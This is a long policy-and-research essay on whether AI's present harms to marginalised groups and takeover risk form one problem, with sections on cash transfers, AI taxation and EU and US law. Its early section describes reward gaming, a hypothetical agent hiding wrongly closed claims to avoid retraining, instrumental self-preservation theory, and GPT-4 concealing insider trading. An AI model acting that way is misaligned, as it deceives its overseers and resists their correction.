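Better labels make disagreements clearer, but they don't show that the harms are part of one problem. To show that, researchers would need to argue that the harms have the same technical cause, that one leads to the other, that the same institutions can deal with both, or that they raise the same moral question.

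### Is a biased score a misaligned goal?

The health-care algorithm is a good example of a shared technical cause, because it predicted cost when hospitals wanted to know who most needed help. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2016, researchers rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Both systems did well on a measure that was a poor substitute for what people wanted.

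But the health-care algorithm could not hide its objective or resist correction. It produced scores in the same way whether or not an auditor was watching, and the manufacturer could greatly reduce the bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. An agent that plans ahead might behave differently. Suppose an AI agent earns a point for each insurance claim it closes and is on course to close 10,000 this year, many of them wrongly. If the insurer finds out, it will retrain the agent, which will then close only 4,000. If the agent can predict this and acts only to maximize its points, it has a reason to conceal the wrongly closed claims.

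Häggström describes the general theory behind this example. With almost any goal, a sufficiently intelligent system would benefit from staying switched on, preserving that goal and acquiring resources. It might also hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. He admits that the theory has not been proven in the way a theorem is.

Language models fall somewhere between a risk score and the systems in this theory. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an illegal inside tip and then concealed this from its simulated manager. Häggström regards such cases as isolated and fairly harmless, but the health-care algorithm was incapable of concealment. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) ask whether failures in existing systems are small versions of the ones that more advanced AI would produce. Researchers who disagree about this can draw opposite conclusions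 about a takeover from the same experiment.

The likeness also fails when a harmful system does exactly what its owner wants, because fixing a faulty proxy helps only if the owner's goal was decent. If a hospital group had bought the health-care algorithm purely to control costs, predicting cost would have been the right target, and sick Black patients would still have lost out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this as a difference between the fields, with safety researchers often looking for a badly specified objective and ethics researchers asking whose interests the objective serves.

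### Does exclusion make a catastrophe more likely?

The harms could be causally connected without resembling each other. In Kasirzadeh's account, accumulated harms weaken society until a shock causes its collapse. Stix and Maas argue more broadly that today's problems affect how vulnerable society will be to more advanced AI, and that surveillance and job automation will probably become more disruptive as the technology improves. The Cambridge essay adds that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality.

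Surveillance is probably the most convincing example, since the same cameras that violate people's rights today could help make a dictatorship permanent.

Present harms could also make a later catastrophe less likely, because scandals sometimes lead to protection. Stix and Maas mention the backlash against an algorithm that the British government used to process visa applications, as well as American laws on AI in video interviews and on bots that pretend to be human. Such scandals could leave a country with better laws and more experienced inspectors. Nobody seems to have tested whether present harms raise or lower the risk overall, and it would be hard to do so without a catastrophe to study.

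Even if the causal claim is true in general, it doesn't apply to every harm. A patient whose diabetes goes untreated because of a biased score may lose her sight, but this makes it hardly any more likely that an AI will escape human control. If preventing catastrophe were the only reason to correct the score, the correction would be a very low priority, yet she has a claim to better treatment whether or not her case contributes to catastrophe.

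### Do the same companies, audits and laws cover both?

Recruiters can use a language model to compare CVs while programmers use the same model as an autonomous agent, so it makes sense for the company that trains it to consider both marginalisation and takeover before releasing it. This matters especially when protection against one harm causes another. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites research showing that hate-speech filters and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, can disadvantage speakers of African American English. A team that checks only whether a filter blocks dangerous messages will not notice that it also blocks harmless ones.

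AI companies often treat the two dangers very differently in their own rules. The leading developers publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. According to Silva, most of these frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no trigger for discrimination. Exceptions include the chip company Nvidia, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale and sends serious cases to an ethics committee, and the AI developer Cohere, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

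Some of this difference is reasonable, because discrimination law already applies to employers who use AI, whereas nobody wrote older laws with escaping AI agents in mind. But a company could fully follow a typical framework and still release a model that consistently rated Black job applicants lower.

Many present harms also don't involve the companies that build the most capable models. The Dutch tax authority ran the childcare benefits system, and the Australian government ran robodebt. Inspecting OpenAI's laboratories would not have protected the victims of either system, and better rules for benefits offices would do little to stop an AI agent from escaping a laboratory. The European Union's AI Act covers both recruitment software and the most capable general-purpose models, but imposes different duties on each.

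The word "audit" can also hide large differences in method. Silva and Oduro compared the abstracts of 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Examination of a model's internal workings | 38% | 2% |
| Data from participants | 1% | 10% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

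Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. These would show when a developer had improved one property at the expense of the other. They would not show whether a particular employer had wrongly rejected anyone, because that requires records of real applicants.

### Who decides, and who bears the cost?

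The moral argument for treating them as one problem is that in both cases some people impose risks on others, usually without asking for their consent. Officials who choose the threshold for investigating fraud also decide how many innocent people their system will accuse. Executives who train an AI system that they think has a small chance of escaping control impose that risk on eight billion people.

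In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining the field by a common purpose, so that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. Research on biased hiring would then belong to the field as fully as research on takeover, and funders could compare projects by how much harm they prevent. They think the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect whose work researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts politicians consult.

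These researchers reject two narrower definitions of AI safety. One restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems and treats bias and privacy as marginal. The other makes it a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude even Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, since he doesn't use engineering methods.

These researchers recognise that their definition leaves out part of the moral question, because disputes about power and legitimacy are not naturally disputes about reducing harm. If the insurer's software in Ana's town paid every claim correctly and the government paid the former claims handlers generously, it might be hard to point to any financial harm, but Ana could still object that nobody had consulted her.

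Roytburg and Miller describe safety as a problem of control and ethics as a problem of justice, and argue that a truly safe system must be just. Whether that is true depends on what "safe" means. A surveillance system that obeyed a dictator perfectly would be under control but unjust. Solving the control problem could even help the dictator, because he would no longer have to worry about the system turning against him.

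Marginalisation and takeover are morally much more alike in terms of consent than in who bears the harm. A benefits office can keep the money it saves by wrongly accusing families, whereas executives who profited before a takeover couldn't expect to keep their gains.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas think the two groups can cooperate without first deciding which of these claims are true. They borrow the legal concept of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters held different philosophies. The approach suits disputes that people can't settle soon about problems they need to deal with now.

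They suggest trying it in four areas: publishing research that others could misuse, regulating military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting people from manipulation and opaque control. For example, a civil-rights lawyer and a longtermist could both support a law restricting manipulative AI without having to convince each other of their reasons. The lawyer might support it because manipulative AI exploits vulnerable customers, and the longtermist because a future government could use such tools to fix its citizens' values permanently.

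Stix and Maas also give historical evidence that experts have more influence when they are united. A public quarrel in 2003 between two scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, helped reduce the debate over nanotechnology to a caricature of two hostile camps. By contrast, biologists agreed on common standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and scientists who opposed missile defences contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting them.

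Three selected cases can't show how often unity works. In the missile-defence example, the scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence as well as a policy, so the example is better evidence for persuading people of a common theory than for setting theory aside.

Stix and Maas acknowledge other limits to the proposal. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Suppose the lawyer and the longtermist both support giving Ben's panel at the insurer the power to switch off the claims software. They may disagree the first time the panel has to use that power, if the lawyer wants the software switched off because it wrongly refuses twice as many claims from immigrants, while the longtermist sees no danger of losing control. Acting quickly can also cut short a discussion that would have led both of them to a better policy. If they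 agree only that AI should be "responsible", they may not have agreed on anything a company must do.

Sætra and Danaher suggest assessing a risk separately from the politics of talking about it. Someone might think that extinction from AI is very unlikely, and also that companies warn about it to avoid regulation. These beliefs need different evidence, and the second doesn't support the first, since a company can exploit a danger that is real.

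Sætra and Danaher recommend assessing AI risks through ordinary risk management, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact and sets the response in proportion to both. For example, a chemical company can take both immediate and long-term problems seriously, cleaning up this year's spills while preparing for a future in which its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable.

The separation is useful but can't be complete. Whoever ranks the risks has to decide whether 980 wrongly accused people count as a medium or a high impact, and nobody can calculate the likelihood of a takeover the way an insurer calculates the likelihood of a house fire. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics consider measuring risk political in itself. They doubt that people who think eugenics shaped the extinction debate would agree to rank the risks with their opponents.

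### Have the two communities started to cooperate?

Stix and Maas report that activists, lawyers and organisations with different priorities had already worked together for years on regulating military AI before 2021. More recently, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has brought both subjects into one conference, although Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tended to put them in separate tracks.

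Published research shows a larger gap between the safety and ethics communities. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and found that, by that measure, 83% of co-authorships stayed within one community.

That figure makes the two fields look more separate than they are. Of the 4,564 authors in the analysis, all with at least two papers, 51% count as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both fields. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller interpret as dependence on a few intermediaries. But the share was still 53% when they assigned the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few authors having unusually many co-authors.

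They also report a more informative result, that a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels are random. This suggests a real but moderate separation. Co-authorship also misses people who use each other's work without writing together.

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by topic. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and slightly overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The share of safety abstracts mentioning such harm hardly changed as the field grew, so there is little sign that safety researchers were taking up the concerns of ethics researchers.

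The paper acknowledges that its definitions partly produce the separation it finds between safety and ethics research. Its definition of safety concentrates on highly capable systems, and it normally assigns research on social bias in language models to ethics. It also covers only titles and abstracts. Still, the separation is striking in work on race. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race, and only three of them describe racial harm in the language of safety.

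The same data give some reason to doubt that safety research is mostly about catastrophe. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training account for 72% of safety papers. Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for only 28 papers, or 1.3%, though the study leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of the work on these subjects appears. The annual number of ethics papers also nearly quadrupled while safety was growing, so ethics lost its lead only because safety grew faster.

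Häggström finds that demands for the other side to stop talking come overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics, often because they think fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He describes his own work as mostly on the safety side, so his impression should be treated with some caution, though he says he had expected equal hostility from both sides.

### What a call for unity can hide

Several critics would not consider closer cooperation progress if the same people stayed in charge. Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats wealthy white men as representative of all humanity. On this view, a promise to protect humanity can sound universal even though the people making it still decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as bias.

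Silva and Oduro go too far when they conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. They did not measure severity, and an event that kills everyone differs from a biased score in ways unrelated to race. But their evidence does show that research can be labelled "safety" and still almost completely ignore particular groups, so adopting Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broader definition would not by itself lead to new studies of harm to Black patients.

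Treating marginalisation and takeover as one problem gives funders a common budget, but it would not settle which studies to fund. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that some people want to help those who are worst off first, while others give more weight to future generations. Two members of a funding committee could therefore agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about its merits.

The choice of committee members could then decide the outcome. If a new funding body chose members in proportion to the 2025 papers in Silva and Oduro's data, safety researchers would have 51% of the seats. Counting only the machine-learning and language conferences, a seemingly technical decision, would raise their share to 60%, because much of the ethics research appears elsewhere.

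Stix and Maas avoid some of this difficulty because they don't ask the communities to merge. They accept that some projects will matter to only one group and regard diversity within a field as generally healthy. The limited agreements they propose are easier to defend than full unity, since each side can support a particular law without letting the other decide what it works on next.

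## What would each account have governments do, and where do the remedies conflict?

People concerned about present harms mostly want audits and rights of appeal. Economists who expect labour's share of income to collapse want changes to taxes and ownership, and people who fear a takeover want slower development of the most capable models. No single measure covers every harm. A government could adopt all of them at once, but some hinder each other.

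### Five measures and the harms they address

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Harm it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and rights of appeal | Wrong or biased decisions | Jobs lost to software that works well |
| Support for displaced workers | Loss of a particular job | A general fall in demand for labour |
| Cash transfers | Loss of income | Loss of influence |
| Wider ownership or taxation of capital | Concentrated income and wealth | Biased decisions, and AI that escapes control |
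| Slower frontier development | Loss of control, and disruption from future models | Harm from systems already in use |

Appeals help only the people who make them. In the earlier example of a benefits office, a system flagged 980 honest claimants. If 60% of them appeal and 90% of the appeals succeed, about 450 still lose out. An audit could find the fault before the system flags anyone. Neither appeals nor audits would help Ana, who lost her job at the insurer to software that may be perfectly accurate.

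Training can help her if employers still need people. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of American courses that prepared low-paid workers for particular industries, and found that the best ones raised earnings by more than 10%. These courses selected applicants carefully and led to jobs that existed. If AI could do those jobs too, better training would mostly affect who got the few that remained.

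### What a large cash-transfer trial found

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a programme that gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. A randomly chosen control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. The trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs.

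OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had often said that AI might make some form of basic income necessary.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the transfers, was about $1,800 a year lower. Because partners also worked less, each dollar a household received reduced its other income by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the money and used the extra time mainly for leisure. They did not find better jobs. Their well-being improved in the first year, but was no different from the control group's in the second and third.

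The drop in working hours is a real drawback today, but it would hardly matter in an economy that no longer needed most people's work. The main question then would be whether people could live well on transfers alone, for decades, with no job to go back to. The trial can't show whether they could, because its payments added to wages instead of replacing them, everybody knew the payments would end, and low-paid workers' wages were rising quickly at the time. It also doesn't test Young's claim that a comfortable life without work would still feel useless, because the participants could still work.

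A thousand recipients are also too few to affect rents, wages or elections, and donors paid for the programme. Giving every American adult $12,000 a year would cost over $3 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the country's output. If wages were disappearing, the government would have to raise that money while losing one of its main sources of tax revenue.

### What to tax when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine this problem in two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that never reach a human consumer. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to a disclosure published with *Public finance in the age of AI*, which adds that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

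They calculate the most that a tax on labour could ever raise:

maximum revenue / output = labour share / (1 + *e* × labour share)

Here *e* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. The table uses 0.5 as an illustration.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
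| 5% | 98% | 5% |

All American taxes together raise about 25% of output. With these numbers, once the labour share fell below about 29%, even the revenue-maximising labour tax could not raise 25% of output. But revenue could still grow while falling as a share of output. If the economy had grown tenfold, 5% of output would be about twice what the United States collects now.

For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption. With a 25% sales tax, $100,000 of savings buys only $80,000 worth of goods, the same as after a one-off 20% levy on the savings. But if the rate never changes, people gain nothing by spending sooner, so the tax doesn't discourage them from investing. An annual tax on ordinary investment returns does discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood give it only a supporting role. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could raise as much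 revenue as all current American taxes.

A 25% sales tax by itself would be hard on Ana, because her payment of 33,000 would buy only 26,400 worth of goods. Korinek and Lockwood therefore assume that the government pays the revenue out equally to everyone. Rich people spend more and so pay more tax, but they get the same amount back as everyone else.

They would also tax economic rents, or returns above what an investor needed to make the investment worthwhile. A high tax on these returns gives the owner of a scarce orbital slot or a monopoly no reason to produce less. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

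The same reasoning applies to special taxes on AI. A tax on tokens, the small units in which language models process text, works like a sales tax if it applies only to final consumers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) builds on this and recommends that researchers in technical AI governance make such taxes a priority. A tax on computing hardware or robots makes investment more expensive, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly reserve it for the second stage.

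Other economists would tax AI earlier. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing it becomes optimal when office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, which could happen soon. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that taxing machines that replace labour could encourage companies to invent ones that make workers more productive. They think such a tax stops working once labour has lost most of its value. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the work of sceptics, who object that robot taxes are difficult to define, administer and justify.

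In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI system that owns all capital, and compare taxing it to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose the AI's capital starts at 1,000 and would grow by 20% a year before tax, after the AI's spending on its own goals. A 10% tax on the resulting 1,200 gives people 120 in the first year and slows growth to 8% a year. A 4% tax gives them 48, but capital then grows by about 15% a year, and after 15 years the lower rate brings in more annually. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. With a different standard assumption about people's preferences, it rises to about 11%.

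The problem with this model is that it assumes the AI will pay the tax. A government that could collect 4% a year from a system that owned everything would still have a great deal of control over it. If the government had already lost that control, the calculation would be useless.

### Owning the machines

Governments could also give people a share of the capital. A sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the returns, as Norway's fund could in principle do with its oil money. Under "universal basic capital", people would own such shares directly. In a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share any exceptionally large profits. Some scholars have proposed taxing AI companies in shares, which would make the public a part-owner.

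Korinek and Lockwood like these arrangements because they work as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but most people still have their wages. If AI replaces most labour, the shares will probably pay a lot. The insurance is much cheaper to buy early, before investors know which of these will happen. A windfall clause depends on the company keeping its promise, and the company may be far more powerful by the time the promise falls due.

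### Income without influence

Tax law could protect Ana's income without giving her a say in anything. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend since 1982, funded by investments that began with oil money. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, which cut each payment to $1,022, and the state's highest court later upheld the veto. The popular dividend was therefore easier to cut than many Alaskans had assumed.

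But in 2018 voters elected a new governor who had promised larger dividends, and in 2022 they received a record $3,284. The dividend recovered partly because its recipients could still vote. This protection might weaken if the state no longer needed them (see the section on gradual disempowerment).

The most efficient tax, a tax on consumption, may also do the least to limit the power of wealthy owners. An owner who spends little and reinvests nearly everything pays little consumption tax each year, while his control over the economy grows. Taxing his capital directly would slow this down, but it would also reduce investment. Korinek and Lockwood's models account for what people consume but not who makes decisions, so they can't be used to work out how much growth is worth giving up to spread power more widely.

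Public ownership could restore some influence if the shares carried votes and people could direct how the fund cast them. It also creates a new problem for safety. If half of Ana's income came from dividends paid by AI companies, a regulator who halted a dangerous model would cut her income. Both Ana and the government would have a financial reason to keep the model running.

### Licences that protect large firms

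A licensing system would require a company to prove that a model was safe before training or releasing it. This could prevent a reckless developer from endangering everyone, but a large company might welcome the licence because it keeps smaller ones out. If the tests, lawyers and security cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it to comply, while one with $40 million would spend half.

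European privacy law is a partial precedent. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising. This suggests that the danger of concentration is real but may be temporary, although a licence is a much higher barrier than a privacy rule.

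Exempting small firms reduces the problem. California's 2025 frontier-AI law, SB 53, applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it requires disclosure rather than a licence. The exemption would be a mistake if a small firm could build an equally dangerous model, for instance by improving one that another developer had released.

Governments could instead accept some concentration and tax the resulting monopoly profits, the kind of tax Korinek and Lockwood favour. The tax would share the profits of a protected market, but a few firms would still control the technology.

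### Who pays for a slower pace?

Slowing development helps displaced workers only if somebody uses the extra time. Suppose the insurer in Ana's town dismisses its 900 claims handlers over three years, and the local college can retrain 150 people a year. After three years, 450 are still waiting for a place. If the dismissals took six years, the college could keep up. Without a college, the slower pace would give the handlers about a year and a half of extra wages on average, then leave them in the same position as the faster one.

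A delay could harm people who have never worked in an office. If a better model would prevent 50,000 deaths a year in poor countries, delaying it by two years would mean 100,000 more deaths. Anyone who wants a delay has to argue either that the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths, as Bostrom does for extinction, or that the benefits don't depend on the models they want to delay.

Some evidence supports the second argument. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had software that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their decisions. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the software. Patients' reported recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups, and OpenAI helped to run the study, so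 the benefit to health remains uncertain. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so a later pause in training new models would not have taken it away from these clinics.

Poorer people can also lose from fast development, as the call-centre agent in Manila might. Governments could reduce the conflict by slowing the training of new models while paying to bring existing ones to clinics and schools. That would not help people with diseases that only a more capable system could cure.

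### Does one agenda crowd out the other in Europe?

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, have duties that include managing risks, checking their data for bias and making human oversight possible. The duties for high-risk systems might have exposed some of the failures described earlier before anyone lost a benefit or a job.

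The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Many of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month before. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

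The stated reasons for the delay are about preparation, although it looks like a victory for people who put catastrophe first. The regulation cites late technical standards and guidance, member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities, and the significant increase in costs if the original date were kept. The European Commission gave much the same reasons when it proposed the change. We can't tell from the dates whether anything else played a part. Showing crowding out would require evidence, such as staffing records or internal correspondence, that officials neglected the high-risk rules because they were working on general-purpose models.

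The same regulation strengthens protection against some present harms. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, although it doesn't require them to look.

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer than the new dates suggest. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can generally keep selling it after December without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Rejected applicants can still rely on discrimination and data-protection law.

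The two agendas could still come to compete inside the EU's AI Office. The office will supervise general-purpose models and many of the applications that companies build on their own models, so the same staff may have to choose between working on a dangerous model and working on a biased application. The regulation requires the Commission to give the office enough staff.

### American measures and calls to slow down

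American laws on frontier AI contain little about who gains and who loses. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its main distributive measure is a plan for a public computing cluster, which would give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar safety duties but has no scheme to share income or ownership.

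Federal policy mentions workers more often, though mostly in connection with training. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised retraining and better data on AI's effects on jobs. A tax law passed that month does more to give people ownership, though it wasn't a response to AI. It puts $1,000 into a stock-market account for every American child born between 2025 and 2028. At 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Parents can add up to $5,000 a year, so children of richer parents will probably end up with much more.

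The calls to slow down focus on control of AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies want help because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

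The open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, doesn't mention jobs, income or ownership. It says AI could bring "a dramatically better future" but doesn't say who would benefit. OpenAI's endorsement comes closer by referring to AI that "benefits everyone".

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state frontier-AI laws called on the laboratories themselves to coordinate, warning that rogue models could endanger essential infrastructure. But an agreement among the largest companies to delay their products could closely resemble a cartel, and one OpenAI employee who signed the July statement acknowledged that a slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

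An earlier and more drastic call did mention marginalisation. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which the AI Safety Newsletter quotes in part, demands a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it can be safe. Its preamble lists both economic obsolescence and extinction among the dangers. Requiring public support would give people like Ana some influence over whether superintelligence is built, but the statement doesn't propose how to share the benefits if it is.

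The July statement doesn't mention distribution, but its signatories may still care about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement. In January he had urged billionaires to support a well-designed tax, warning that otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob", according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz thinks so many important people signed the July statement because it asked for so little. Some of them would probably not have signed if it had demanded a tax on their employers' profits.
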